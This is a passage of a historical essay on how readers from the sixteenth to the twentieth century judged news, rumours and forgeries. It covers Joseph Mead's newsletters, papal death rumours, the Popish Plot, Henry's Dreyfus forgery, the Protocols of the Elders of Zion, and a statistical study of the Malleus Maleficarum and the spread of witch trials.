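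Printed news came from no particular person, and gentlemen despised it. Its sellers began by imitating what people already trusted. In the chapter *Building a New Standard of News Credibility*, Randall says that printers presented pamphlets as government information or private letters, and that some, perhaps many, were genuine but many others were not. The false ones were minor forgeries. Later, writers stopped relying on other people's honour and asked readers to judge the text itself. They offered a plain style, corroborating detail and even open partiality, perhaps because readers can allow for a bias they know about.

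Murder pamphlets used similar methods. Emma Whipday's chapter in Davies and Fletcher's collection *News in Early Modern Europe* (2014) describes one from 1573 that listed local people who agreed that "this is true". Another, from 1603, closed with four testimonies to the victim's good character, each with many signatures. Such names were useful to buyers who lived nearby and could ask. For other buyers they were weak evidence, because a writer could invent witnesses as easily as anything else. Readers who judged by plain style and convincing detail rewarded the most skilful liars as well as honest reporters.

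In the last stage, readers stopped looking for one trustworthy text and compared many doubtful ones instead. In *Extensive News*, the chapter on this change, Randall argues that newswriters had to attack the assumption that a lord's word deserved more trust than a stranger's. The habit of comparison began in the late sixteenth century, spread much faster once corantos appeared, and was "remarkably complete by 1637".

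Corantos were easy to compare. The earliest surviving newspaper in English, dated 2 December 1620, which Randall quotes in the book's *Introduction*, reported a great battle near Prague between the king of Bohemia and the emperor's forces. The editor had four letters about the battle, but they disagreed, so he declined to say what had happened and told readers to wait for the next post. The Battle of White Mountain had ended in a rout of the Bohemian army on 8 November, more than three weeks earlier. Although the editor was honest about his uncertainty, his readers still did not know the outcome of one of the most important battles of the century.

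"Complete" is a strong word for a change in habits of mind, and Randall's evidence is about news of war and the people who wrote about it. Agreement between reports also adds little if they copy one another. *'It is No Time Now to Enquire of Forraine Occurrents'* (Rolfe, 2016) quotes the historian Paul Arblaster on how news-writers in all the major cities copied each other's newsletters, in whole or in part. Readers had little chance of tracing this copying. Randall's earlier article, *Joseph Mead, Novellante* (2006), mentions that a bibliography of more than 400 corantos contains only two that name the source of a report.

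### Joseph Mead's letters

Joseph Mead, the reader in that article's title, was a fellow of Christ's College, Cambridge. From about 1619 until 1631 he wrote nearly every week to Sir Martin Stuteville, a Suffolk gentleman who lived away from the main carriers' routes, and he more than once signed himself "your faithfull Novellante", or newsmonger. He had excellent sources. William Boswell was a clerk of the Privy Council, the king's chief advisers. James Meddus was a clergyman who lived near the Royal Exchange, where foreign newsletters arrived. John Pory wrote news for a living and charged one viscount £20 a year for a weekly letter, more than a labourer earned in a year.

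Mead sorted what they sent him under headings such as "Out of Printed newes" and "Partly out of Printed newes partly lettres", so that Stuteville could tell which was which. He thought poorly of much of the print. He called one coranto of March 1623 "nothing but an old repetition", but he had to take it because the stationers sent regular customers whatever they had. He also knew that the authorities said some of the printed news was invented. In September 1621 he wrote that the stationer Thomas Archer was in prison "for making or adding to Corrantoes", and that another man now had a licence to print them.

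The reports Mead received could be hard to reconcile. In August 1622 one London correspondent passed on news from Antwerp that the enemy had ambushed 4,000 musketeers on their way to join Count Mansfeld, who was fighting on the Protestant side, and killed most of them. A second correspondent cited a four-day-old letter from Brussels saying that Mansfeld had lost his vanguard but then fought the Spanish general Córdoba and held the field. He also cited letters from Zeeland, in the Protestant Netherlands, that put the enemy's losses at 3,000 and Mansfeld's at 2,000. People in Catholic Brussels had good reason to play down a Protestant success, so a letter from there reporting one deserved extra weight, unless an English agent had written it. The fight was probably the Battle of Fleurus, in which Mansfeld's army broke through but lost much of its infantry. If so, both accounts were partly right.

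In the summer of 1625, plague in London stopped the carriers and Mead lost most of his sources. Early that September, Cambridge was full of talk that King Charles had caught the plague and recovered. Mead "laught at it as an idle rumour", Rolfe relates, until several senior men of the university, whom he names, assured him that it was true, "which made me stagger in my unbileefe". There seems to be no good evidence that Charles ever had the plague. Despite his good reasons for doubt and his practice in comparing texts, Mead wavered because respectable people vouched for the story, although they were probably repeating the same talk he had heard. He had done better a week earlier, when people on the coast feared that the Spanish fleet at Dunkirk was about to land an army. Mead thought them "more afrayd then hurt", and no army came.

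Two cases are too few to measure how well Mead judged news, but his editors have already gathered much of the evidence needed. Wedgbury (1991), in *An edition of the letters (1621-1625) of the Reverend Joseph Mead*, transcribed 154 letters and used other contemporary sources to confirm or refute their news where possible. D. A. J. Cockburn's *Critical edition of the letters of the Reverend Joseph Mead, 1626-1627* (1994) does the same for the later letters, suggests reasons for Mead's mistakes, and shows that he graded his sources through small differences of wording. A researcher could use these notes to count how often the reports Mead favoured proved true, and how often the ones he doubted did. That would come as close to a measure of discernment as anything from the period, though Mead had a friend in the Privy Council office and may not have been typical.

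### People who left no diaries

*Rumour, news and popular political opinion in Elizabethan and early Stuart England* (Fox, 1997) uses evidence from the assizes, the courts that tried serious crimes in the counties, and evidence that magistrates sent to the Privy Council to study what poorer people made of the news. Spreading false rumours about the crown could bring a fine and the pillory, and under Elizabeth I a second conviction for seditious words carried the death penalty. Most of the accused were yeomen, craftsmen, labourers and the like, who got their news by asking travellers at inns and markets.

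Fox follows one rumour across south Wales in the later 1620s. A robber in Carmarthenshire shook off his pursuers by shouting that the king was dead. The story reached Llanelli, and around noon on a Tuesday a ferryman on the river Loughor saw at least a hundred people coming towards him, crying. By then many of them also believed that the Spaniards had landed. By the time they reached Swansea, the story was that the king's favourite, the Duke of Buckingham, had poisoned the king. Swansea's chief officer called out the militia, announced the news in the market square and sent word to Neath, where the leading men of the county heard it by three o'clock. Two Cornish sailors heard local tradeswomen say that the news had come by post from the Council of Wales. They sailed home, and by Friday they were telling people in Cornwall that Buckingham was in prison for the murder.

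Each addition matched something people already feared, and the tradeswomen also gave the robber's lie an official source. Here the county's leading men did no better than the "vulgar", who officials liked to say would believe anything. Rumours of Catholic risings, which were common long before the Popish Plot of 1678, could spread in the same way, through chains of people who each heard them from somebody they knew. The old rule of trusting an honest messenger fails when someone earlier in the chain was dishonest.

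Some people learned to discount particular sources. Clothiers and carriers returning from London to the Berkeley district of Gloucestershire came over Simondshall Hill, and invented so much on the way that locals would cry "Simondshall newes!" when they suspected a story or later found it false. The locals seem to have judged these stories well, although it isn't clear that they could tell the travellers' inventions from their accurate reports.

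Printed news could also correct a rumour, though not for long. On a Wednesday soon after Charles I came to the throne, a shoemaker named Henry Denne announced in a Wisbech shop that the king was dead. The owner replied that he had read in a book at King's Lynn that the king had gone to Greenwich, and Denne thanked God that the report was false. By Friday he was telling people that the king had been "made away within theise three dayes". The book was too old to disprove this new version.

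Fox cautions that the courts took notice only of talk that seemed dangerous, so outrageous remarks are easier to find than ordinary ones. A labourer who heard that the king was dead and ignored it left no trace. Nobody can calculate from these records what share of the people who heard a rumour believed it, or whether that share fell. Fox does find more informed and more measured political talk by the late 1620s, and thinks better news was probably one cause. But people may have known more because accurate reports reached them more often, without any improvement in their judgement.

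### Is the pope dead?

Most rumours are hard to check after four hundred years, but rumours that a pope had died can be checked against the recorded date of his death. John Hunt studied them for another chapter in Davies and Fletcher, mainly through avvisi, ambassadors' dispatches and the diary of a Roman gentleman, Giacinto Gigli. Romans had good reason to care whether the pope was dead, because papal law lapsed until the cardinals elected a successor. In that interval, the city's magistrates gained power and freed debtors and petty criminals from jail, people settled scores, and crowds looted.

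Romans looked for signs that a pope was dying. They noticed when he missed a ceremony, and they paid attention to comets, eclipses and astrologers. A missed ceremony was weak evidence, since popes were usually old and often ill. The transfer of dangerous prisoners to the fortress of Castel Sant'Angelo, out of reach of the magistrates' amnesty, was more useful. Papal officials ordered it only when a pope's condition seemed hopeless, and they delayed it as long as they could because they knew what people would conclude. But Innocent X lived for another four years after his family had the prisoners moved, and the false alarm set off a spate of violence.

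Popes tried to prove that they were well by appearing in public. Clement VIII showed himself on a balcony in November 1602, and at Easter 1644 Urban VIII gave his blessing from a window, propped up by servants. People said that the servants had unstitched his sleeves to dress him because they feared that moving his arms would kill him. The Romans who still doubted his health were right, since he died four months later.

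Rumours were often wrong, or at least early. On 11 July 1590, six weeks before Sixtus V died, the Jewish traders in Piazza Navona heard that he was dead, packed up their goods and fled to the ghetto. Their caution was reasonable, because they were likely targets for looters and a false alarm cost them only a day's trade. But other Romans took their flight as proof of the death, and the governor had several Jews imprisoned and tortured for starting the rumour.

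Some people acted on rumours that would benefit them if true. In 1621, the day after Paul V fell ill, leaders of the civic watch opened the prisons, although he was still alive. In 1605 the head of one district brought out his standard as if Clement VIII were already dead, and a newsletter writer counted him among those who wanted the pope gone. Hunt quotes the sociologist Jean-Noël Kapferer, who argues that rumours carry information "we want to believe". This resembles partisan belief, except that the motive is personal advantage. Other Romans had a reason to judge such rumours accurately, because merchants and bankers bet on how long popes would live until Gregory XIV banned the practice in 1591.

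The episodes that survive in avvisi and dispatches are mostly those that led to some disturbance, since newsletter writers had little reason to record an evening when Romans heard a rumour and rightly ignored it. Hunt does not calculate how often each sign preceded a death.

### Did the flood of news breed doubt?

People at the time constantly complained about the news, and *Introduction* (Van Groesen and Müller, 2024), the opening chapter of a volume on distance and credibility, collects some of their complaints. A Marburg professor wrote in 1557 that liars lie about faraway places because nobody goes there to check. In 1638 rivals of an Amsterdam newspaper editor advised him "to lie some more about Brazil", which was far enough away. The Spanish poet Francisco de Quevedo thought that news from abroad falls like rain, "and so do lies".

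In London, Ben Jonson mocked the news trade in *The Staple of News* (1626), a comedy set partly in an office that sells absurd stories to fools. Its proprietor, Cymbal, deals in handwritten news and says that once news is printed it "leaves, sir, to be news". Gossip Tattle boasts that her friends supply better stories than the office does. The play also has a running joke about Nathaniel Butter, one of the main publishers of corantos (Lena Steveker, in Davies and Fletcher). Two years earlier, Thomas Middleton's far more popular *A Game at Chess* had shown a villain using forged letters to give an attacker an alibi. Audiences evidently understood that both printed and handwritten material could be false. But Jonson's joke depends on a public that believes everything, and people who laugh at that public aren't necessarily any better at judging news.

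Brendan Dooley's *The Social History of Skepticism* (1999), which deals mainly with seventeenth-century Italy, gives a gloomier account. Dooley argues that newsletter writers and gazetteers published so much unreliable and partisan news that readers came to doubt whether anyone could establish the truth about recent events, and that this doubt spread to the writing of history. If he is right, the news trade's main effect on educated people was general scepticism, which the habits Randall describes could at best partly prevent.

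The two accounts are hard to tell apart from what people wrote on a given day, because someone waiting for confirmation and someone who has given up on the news will both refuse to believe the latest report. The two kinds of reader differ in what they do when confirmation arrives. Weinsberg and Mead were the first kind, since neither would have taken such trouble over the news if he had thought all reports were worthless. The Roman crowds don't fit Dooley's account either, because they had not learned to ignore rumours about the pope after almost eighty years of false alarms. A false report of Pius IV's death set off violence in 1565, and in January 1644 rumours about Urban VIII still led officials to barricade the palace that held his statue.

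Randall has the impression that Mead became more comfortable with corantos as the 1620s went on, but admits to having no quotations that would prove it. If distrust had been growing among English readers, Mead should have liked them less over time.

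## Case histories: three forgeries before and after exposure

Letters and court files seldom show what people believed after a story was disproved, because by then most writers had moved on to other news. A few famous fabrications are better documented. The Popish Plot, the letter Major Henry forged against Alfred Dreyfus, and the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* all reached the courts, and each kept some believers after the proof was public.

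### Titus Oates and the Popish Plot

Titus Oates was an English clergyman who studied at Jesuit colleges in Spain and France in 1677 and 1678, and both expelled him. Back in London, he and another anti-Catholic clergyman, Israel Tonge, wrote a story that Jesuits were planning to murder Charles II. The National Archives' *Fictitious treasons* describes the surviving manuscript of 45 pages and 81 items. An acquaintance of Tonge's warned the king in August 1678.

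The Plot was mostly a false report backed by sworn testimony, but it also involved forgeries. According to Pollock's *The Popish Plot* (1903), forged letters were sent to a Jesuit at Windsor on 31 August. When the Privy Council showed Oates five letters, supposedly by well-known priests, he named the writer of each at a glance. The councillors were amazed and began to take the story more seriously. But Oates would have recognised the letters just as easily if he had forged them himself, so naming the writers was no evidence that the letters were genuine.

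Charles was better at testing Oates's story. Oates claimed to have met Don John of Austria in Spain, and the king, who had met Don John, asked what he looked like. Oates got it badly wrong. Charles told the French ambassador that there was no truth in the Plot, but two events that autumn made it look far more credible. On 17 October searchers found the body of Sir Edmund Berry Godfrey, the magistrate who had taken Oates's sworn statement. Nobody has established who killed him. Then the papers of Edward Coleman, the Duchess of York's secretary, turned out to include genuine letters asking for foreign money to get Parliament dissolved. McKenzie (2023) points out in *Victor Stater, Hoax*, a review of a recent history of the Plot, that suspicions of secret dealings between the court and France were also well founded. None of this showed that Jesuits meant to kill the king, but Londoners who became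 more worried in October 1678 were responding to real evidence.

Both houses of Parliament endorsed Oates's story, resolving that there was a "damnable and hellish plot". In 1679 Oates published his *True Narrative* by order of the House of Lords, and printers sold authorised accounts of the trials. A careful reader who chose sources by reputation, which is usually good advice, would have believed Oates.

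By the middle of July 1679, London juries had sent 13 men to their deaths for the Plot or for Godfrey's murder. Historians disagree on the final total. Pollock holds Oates responsible for 15 deaths, other counts reach at least 22, and the National Archives gives almost 40. The totals probably differ partly because only some include priests whom provincial courts condemned simply for being priests.

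### Acquittals, perjury and a stubborn House of Commons

The turning point came on 18 July 1679, when a jury acquitted Sir George Wakeman, the queen's physician, and three Benedictine monks. Sir Philip Lloyd, a clerk of the Privy Council, had testified that Oates told the council he knew nothing more against Wakeman. *The Acquittal of Sir George Wakeman*, an article by the historian J. P. Kenyon, records that the council accepted Lloyd's duty to give evidence but suspended him that October for saying in a coffee house that he did not believe in any plot against the king's person. A year later the Commons expelled two members for discrediting the Plot. While voicing doubt was this dangerous, public statements must have made belief in the Plot look more widespread than it was.

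Wakeman's acquittal may reflect political pressure rather than jurors learning to see through Oates. The National Archives stresses that convicting someone so close to the queen would have had extraordinary political consequences for Charles, and judges served at his pleasure. Sir William Scroggs, the Lord Chief Justice, had jeered at earlier defendants but now turned against the prosecution's case.

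Later verdicts were mixed. Juries acquitted Sir Thomas Gascoigne, a Yorkshire Catholic, in February 1680 and the Earl of Castlemaine that June. In July a court at York acquitted three lay defendants but convicted a priest, Thomas Thwing. Protestants from the county sat on the juries in the Yorkshire cases, and they may have judged well because they knew the defendants, an advantage that strangers lacked. The Lords condemned Viscount Stafford in December 1680, and in July 1681, two years after Wakeman's acquittal, the Crown executed Oliver Plunket, the Catholic archbishop of Armagh.

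Almost all the condemned men died insisting they were innocent, and Abney (2023), in *Fake news, or the Horrid Popish Plot*, relates that crowds began to listen to their last words in silence, some in tears. The journalist Roger L'Estrange exposed the contradictions in the witnesses' stories in his periodical *The Observator*. The judge Francis North wanted someone to write a book undeceiving the public, but he doubted that "laying down facts" would be enough. People would have to accept that their own generation had killed men for an imaginary crime.

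In May 1685, three months after James, the late king's Catholic brother, came to the throne, juries convicted Oates of two perjuries. One was his claim under oath that he had attended a Jesuit meeting in London on 24 April 1678. Witnesses from the college at St Omer swore that he had been with them in France that day. The Jesuits had met in London on that date, so he had probably based his lie on something he heard at the college. Judge Jeffreys sentenced him to whippings, life imprisonment and the pillory every year, and told the court that the nation had been "too long besotted" and should take more care in future.

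Nearly seven years had passed since Oates first told his story, and little of the evidence against him was new. Most of the same witnesses had testified at the earlier trials, where the juries did not believe them. The Commons stressed this in the summer of 1689, after the Protestants William and Mary had replaced James, when Parliament considered a bill to reverse the judgments against Oates. According to British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 10*, they said that the prosecution had spent more than £3,000, treated the jurors and picked them to suit the court. They also argued that the perjuries concerned only "the Circumstance of Time" and left the substance of the story untouched. They rejected a clause disqualifying Oates as a witness, in case the world inferred "their disbelief of the Popish Plot".

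The Lords trusted the jurors, some of them leading merchants, more than Oates. But the Lords still assured the Commons that they did not intend "to bring in Question the Popish Plot", according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 14*. Eleven years after Oates began making his accusations, neither house would say publicly that the conspiracy had never existed.

The Commons had reason to doubt the verdicts, since James's judges would probably have secured a conviction whether or not Oates had lied. The testimony of the St Omer witnesses was much stronger evidence because so many of them agreed, but the Commons suggested that Jesuits might teach their novices that an oath before Protestant magistrates hardly counted. Anyone who believed this would give no weight to Catholic testimony, or even to dying speeches.

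The Plot did fade. Oates lived on a royal pension, largely forgotten, until 1705, and historians now argue only over who exploited him. Exposure ruined his credibility, but there is little sign that it made the public better at judging similar stories about Catholics. In June 1688, three years after Jeffreys's warning, many Protestants believed that the queen's newborn son was another woman's baby, smuggled into the palace in a warming pan. That December, townspeople in much of England took up arms after false reports that Irish soldiers were coming to massacre Protestants.

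### The letter Major Henry made

In December 1894 a French court-martial convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish artillery officer, of passing secrets to the German embassy. The main evidence was an unsigned handwritten list of documents, later known as the bordereau. The note was genuine, but in 1896 Lieutenant Colonel Georges Picquart, the head of counter-espionage, discovered that the spy who wrote it was another officer, Major Ferdinand Esterhazy.

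Hubert-Joseph Henry, an officer in Picquart's department, then set out to strengthen the case against Dreyfus. Late in 1896 he produced a letter in which the Italian military attaché in Paris seemed to agree with his German colleague to deny any dealings with "this Jew". Henry took the heading and signature from a real letter and pasted his own text between them.

In February 1898 the novelist Émile Zola stood trial for libel after accusing the army's leaders of framing Dreyfus. General de Boisdeffre, the chief of the general staff, told the jury that the letter was authentic, and the jury convicted Zola. In July the war minister, Godefroy Cavaignac, read the letter to the Chamber of Deputies, which voted to post his speech in every commune in France. Picquart announced that he could prove the letter was a forgery, and within days the authorities arrested him.

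The proof came from Cavaignac's own staff. On the evening of 13 August 1898 Captain Louis Cuignet was checking the file by lamplight when he noticed that the faint ruled lines on the paper were one colour at the top and bottom and another in the middle. Neither he nor Cavaignac wanted to help Dreyfus, so the finding was hard to dismiss as a trick by Dreyfus's supporters. Henry confessed to the minister on 30 August, and guards found him dead in his cell the next day, with his throat cut.

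The forgery lasted about 22 months, though the public knew of the letter for only the last six. The exposure was unusually complete because the forger confessed to Cavaignac, a minister who was sure that Dreyfus was guilty. Boisdeffre resigned at once. Several newspapers that had opposed a retrial now accepted one, and the government sent the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Cavaignac also resigned, but still maintained that Dreyfus was a traitor.

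Within days the royalist writer Charles Maurras defended Henry, arguing that he had forged the letter for the public good, as a substitute for real proofs too dangerous to publish. This excuse made the missing evidence a reason for confidence, because nobody could expect to see secret proofs.

### What 25,000 donors believed

In December 1898 the antisemitic newspaper *La Libre Parole* opened a subscription so that Henry's widow could sue Joseph Reinach, a politician who had accused her husband of being Esterhazy's accomplice. In about a month it collected some 25,000 contributions worth 131,000 francs, averaging about five francs each. The newspaper printed lists of donors and their messages, many of them viciously antisemitic. The poet Paul Valéry gave three francs, "not without reflection".

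This is an unusually good count of people who took Henry's side after his exposure and paid to do so, although many signed only with initials, an occupation or a short description of themselves. The donors were roughly one in 1,500 of France's population of about 38 million. That is a minimum for the number who felt this way, and the total could have been many times higher, since most sympathisers would not have read the newspaper or had money to spare.

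The list of donations is a poor measure of belief in the forged letter, because few donors can have thought it genuine after Henry's confession. They might have given because they still thought Dreyfus guilty, wanted to defend the army or hated Jews, and the list doesn't record their motives.

A fair-minded person could still have believed Dreyfus guilty after Henry's confession. Henry made the letter almost two years after the conviction, so it could not have misled the original judges. His exposure was still relevant, because an officer with good evidence has less reason to forge any. Suppose someone was 90% sure of Dreyfus's guilt before hearing of the letter, and a forgery like Henry's was three times as likely if Dreyfus was innocent. The odds of guilt would fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so the person should still have been 75% sure. Some donors may have reasoned like this, though the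 messages do not suggest that many did.

French courts also disagreed. In June 1899 the Court of Cassation annulled the 1894 conviction on the grounds that Esterhazy had written the bordereau and that the army had secretly shown Dreyfus's judges a document. That September a new court-martial at Rennes again convicted Dreyfus, by five votes to two, but found "extenuating circumstances". The president pardoned him within days, and the Court of Cassation cleared him in 1906.

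Some of Dreyfus's opponents never changed their minds. In 1908 a journalist shot Dreyfus in the arm at a public ceremony, and a Paris jury acquitted the journalist. When a court convicted Maurras in 1945 of collaborating with Nazi Germany, he cried out that it was Dreyfus's revenge. But by then belief in Dreyfus's guilt was largely confined to the far right, and the courts and most of the press had long since abandoned it.

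### A plagiarised plan for world domination

The *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* is presented as a record of meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to rule the world. A Russian newspaper first published it in 1903. Nobody has established for certain who wrote it, though many historians have suspected the tsar's secret police. Emigrants fleeing the Russian Revolution carried it west, and a British edition appeared in 1920. That May *The Times* of London described it as disturbing and puzzling and called for an inquiry.

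*The Times* ended up investigating the *Protocols* itself. In August 1921 its Constantinople correspondent, Philip Graves, showed that the text copied a satire against Napoleon III that a French lawyer, Maurice Joly, had published in the 1860s. Joly's book had nothing to do with Jews. JTA, a Jewish news agency, listed a fantasy by the German novelist Hermann Goedsche as the second source. Graves printed passages from Joly beside the *Protocols*. The historian Norman Cohn later counted more than 160 passages taken from Joly, making up two-fifths of the text. Any reader could check this proof, whereas only someone with access to the army's file could have checked the paper of Henry's letter.

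The proof of forgery came 18 years after the first Russian publication, but only about a year and a half after the British one. *The Times*, at first unsure whether the *Protocols* was genuine, was now certain it was forged. The book lost most of its respectable readers in Britain but did very well elsewhere. *Time* magazine, covering the later court case in Switzerland, described it as "still widely read and widely believed" despite the findings of 1921.

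Defenders of *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion* no longer relied on evidence of its origins. The American carmaker Henry Ford, whose newspaper had promoted the book, told an interviewer in February 1921 that it "fit in with what is going on". Ford apologised in 1927, after a libel suit. Adolf Hitler wrote in *Mein Kampf* that when a leading newspaper called the book a forgery, this was the best proof that it was genuine. By that reasoning a denial counted as proof, and silence would presumably have counted as an admission, so no response from the accused could weaken the charge.

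In 1933 Swiss Jewish organisations sued local Nazi sympathisers in Bern under a law against trashy and obscene literature for distributing *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*. The main question became whether the text was genuine. On 14 May 1935, after 17 months of proceedings, Judge Walter Meyer ruled that it was a forgery and called it "ridiculous nonsense" (quoted at length in Tel Aviv University's *90 Years Since the Berne Trials*). JTA reported that he acquitted three of the five defendants for lack of evidence linking them to the distribution, and fined the others 50 and 20 francs because he did "not wish to create martyrs".

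The Nazis rejected the verdict, although JTA's review of the week's news had predicted that they would now have to look for a new argument against the Jews. In 1937 an appeal court acquitted the two remaining defendants because the Bernese law applied to obscene publications, not political ones, according to EHRI's *Prozess um die "Protokolle der Weisen von Zion"*, an archive's description of the judgment. The acquittal allowed anyone to claim that the distributors had won, even though both courts had found the text to be a fake, according to a newspaper report in the same archive (EHRI's *The Protocols of the Wise Men of Zion's trial*).

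Publishers have reprinted the book in many languages since, and the Palestinian group Hamas cited it in its charter of 1988. Schlottmann (2013) notes in *Out of the Archives* that people still sometimes cite it as authentic. No one has a count of its believers comparable to the list of Henry's donors, and the number of editions shows only that publishers thought it worth printing.

### Who changed their minds

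The three cases only partly fit a pattern in which courts, newspapers and uncommitted people accepted the evidence while partisans held out. *The Times* changed its view of the *Protocols*, and French newspapers changed their position on a retrial. The Court of Cassation and both courts in Bern judged the evidence correctly.

Other institutions did badly, usually because their members would have had to admit a terrible mistake. The officers at Rennes were judging the honour of their own generals, and some members of the Commons in 1689 had sat in the parliaments that pursued the Plot. The judges in Bern had no such stake in the *Protocols*. This suggests that an institution's independence from the original error matters more than whether it is a court or a newspaper, though three cases are too few to prove it.

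The uncommitted are the hardest group to study, because they gave no money and wrote few pamphlets. The best evidence from England is probably the weeping crowds at the executions, and nobody counted them. Historians also risk circular reasoning if they call people partisans because they went on believing after the exposure, since partisans then never change their minds by definition. A proper test would have to sort people into groups before the exposure, which is possible for a few individuals. Cavaignac was sure of Dreyfus's guilt both before and after Henry's confession. Picquart also believed Dreyfus guilty at first, but changed his mind when he recognised Esterhazy's handwriting. Even a committed person can apparently change, though Picquart lost his career and his freedom for doing so.

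In all three cases, those who stood by the accusation after the exposure either gave up the disputed evidence or stopped caring whether it was genuine. The Commons called Oates's perjury a matter of dates, Maurras called Henry's letter a stand-in for real proofs, and Ford said that the *Protocols* fitted events. Proving that a document is a forgery removes one reason for a belief, but it may have little effect on people who hold the belief for other reasons.

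### Why the *Protocols* lasted

The Popish Plot and the Henry letter concerned particular people at particular times. Oates said that Jesuits were about to murder Charles II, but the king died of natural causes in 1685. The law later barred Catholics from the throne, so the story lost most of its political use. Henry's letter was about one officer, and the discovery of the real spy explained the evidence better.

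The *Protocols* names no conspirators and gives no dates for checking its predictions, so a reader can match it to almost any war, strike or bank failure. This fit has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because predictions that vague are about as likely to fit if they are false as if they are true. Ford thought the fit was evidence.

The book is also easy to reuse. A letter about Dreyfus was of little use outside France, but a publisher anywhere can print the *Protocols* for readers who have never heard of Graves or the Bern trial. Cheap print spread the correction too, but publishers who wanted to sell the book had no reason to include it.

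Political power is another possible explanation for the survival of the *Protocols*. The Nazi state promoted it for 12 years, and later governments and movements have found it useful. Oates also had official backing, but he lost it when the politics changed. The *Protocols* differs from the other two cases in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from three examples which difference did most to keep it alive.

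### The fabrications nobody remembers

These cases are a biased sample. Historians study these forgeries because many people believed them and they did great harm. Fabrications that failed at once left little trace, and some of the few still on record are there only because they were connected to a famous one.

A few years before the Plot, Oates and his father brought a false charge against a schoolmaster in Hastings. According to Pollock, the charge collapsed, and Oates went to jail to await an action for £1,000 in damages, but escaped. If he had stopped there, hardly anyone would know that the town had caught him. Before Tonge met Oates, his quarterly attacks on Rome had also failed to interest Protestant London.

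In October 1679, while belief in the Plot was still strong, an informer named Thomas Dangerfield led a search of the lodgings of Colonel Mansell, an opponent of the Duke of York, where papers had been planted to suggest a Presbyterian conspiracy. Pollock dates Dangerfield's arrest to the same day, and the discovery of more papers in a Catholic midwife's meal tub to nine days later. Londoners who had believed Oates for a year rejected another invented plot in little more than a week, perhaps because it accused Presbyterians rather than Catholics.

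Nobody knows how many fabrications failed to fool the public, so nobody can calculate what share succeeded, or whether that share fell over time. Adding more famous cases, such as the corpse factory story of the First World War, would not solve the problem, because they became famous in the same way. All three forgeries here also accused members of a distrusted religious minority, and powerful people gained from each accusation. These three cases probably overstate how long an ordinary fabrication survives its exposure.

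## Statistical reconstruction: witch trials and the Great Fear of 1789

Researchers can reduce the bias towards famous cases by collecting data on a whole region, including the towns where nothing happened. One recent study does this for witch trials in Central Europe, and another for the Great Fear, a panic about brigands that crossed France in the summer of 1789. The data record what towns did but not what people believed. They concern false reports, except for one possible forgery, an endorsement printed with a manual for witch-hunters.

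### Kramer's manual and its endorsements

The historian Brian Levack estimates that European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft between 1450 and 1750 and executed about half of them. Belief in harmful magic was much older, but medieval authorities had seldom acted on it. In the fifteenth century, theologians developed a more alarming theory, in which witches made pacts with the devil and conspired against Christian society.

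The *Malleus Maleficarum*, or *Hammer of Witches*, brought this theory to magistrates. The Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer wrote it and published it at Speyer in 1486 or 1487. It combined theology with practical instructions for questioning and convicting suspects, and it allowed judges much more freedom than usual to use torture and hearsay. Printers had issued 28 editions by 1650, at a time when most books had only one.

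Church authorities had obstructed Kramer's earlier witch-hunts, so he had good reason to want endorsements. Some editions of his *Malleus Maleficarum* included a papal bull, an imperial decree against witches and an approval from the theology faculty at Cologne. The bull was genuine, but the pope issued it in 1484, before the book existed.

The Cologne approval is more doubtful. In the first part, four professors guardedly approve the book, and in the second, a larger group endorses general statements about witchcraft. The archivist Joseph Hansen argued in 1898 that Kramer had forged the second part, citing reports that two of the professors denied any involvement. Many historians accepted his argument, but some later scholars have defended the document. A magistrate in a distant town could not have determined whether it was genuine either.

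Kramer seems to have believed most of what he wrote, and the professors shared his mistake, so even a genuine approval would have misled people. The witch trials therefore test whether readers could tell that respected experts were wrong, which is harder than spotting a forgery.

### First trials in 553 cities

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether printing the *Malleus* helped witch-hunting to spread. They recorded the year of the first witchcraft trial, if any, in each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire. About a quarter of the cities held at least one trial. They took the date and place of each edition of the *Malleus* from a catalogue of early printed books.

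The analysis covers 1400 to 1650 and follows each city only until its first trial, which leaves 125,163 city-year observations. It therefore shows how trials spread to new cities, but not how many people died. It also leaves out villages and small towns, where many trials took place.

The researchers used a Bayesian logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an event when the other factors stay the same. The Bayesian version starts from a rough assumption about how large the effects could be, updates it with the data, and gives a range of plausible values. The table shows some of the study's coefficients converted into odds. Each row gives the effect of raising one factor by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation.

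| Factor | Odds of a first trial multiplied by | 89% range |
|---|---|---|
| Editions of the *Malleus* in the past 10 years | 1.30 | 1.03 to 1.73 |
| The same editions, weighted by nearness to the city | 0.88 | 0.63 to 1.07 |
| People tried in the past 10 years, weighted by nearness | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.7 |
| Number of direct trade links | 1.27 | 1.12 to 1.45 |
| Links to cities that were themselves well connected | 11.8 | 1.4 to 109 |

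When the number of recent editions rose one standard deviation above its average, from 1.09 to 2.82, the odds of a first trial rose by 29.7%. In an average year, roughly one in 900 of the cities that had not yet held a trial began one, and the increase makes that about one in 700. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the effect modest but suspect that it would look larger if they knew how many copies each edition had and where those copies went.

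Cities near a place of printing were no more likely to start trials than cities far away. The researchers' explanation, that books travel easily, is reasonable, but it leaves only weak evidence for the finding about print. The count of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the 29.7% comes from comparing years with more and fewer editions. Anything else that changed over the same years could have produced it. For example, printers issued no editions between 1520 and 1574, and witch trials also slowed in much of Europe for part of that time. The Reformation may have caused both.

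Trials in nearby places had a much larger effect. Particular people were probably responsible for some of this. In 1484 Kramer helped to convict two women at Ravensburg, and a local chaplain who had worked with him then moved to nearby Isny and promoted a hunt that killed dozens. Councils also watched their neighbours, and another town's convictions and confessions seemed to be independent confirmation of what the *Malleus* said. The confessions agreed because interrogators who used the same manual put the same questions to people under torture, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

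### Did demand for persecution drive the printing?

Printers choose books they expect to sell, so they may have issued the *Malleus* because magistrates already wanted to hunt witches. The editions would then be a result of the persecution and not a cause. Doten-Snitker and colleagues reply that only five of the nine cities where printers issued the book held any trials, and that three of those held none after 1489. If local demand had driven the printing, they would expect more trials in the cities that printed it.

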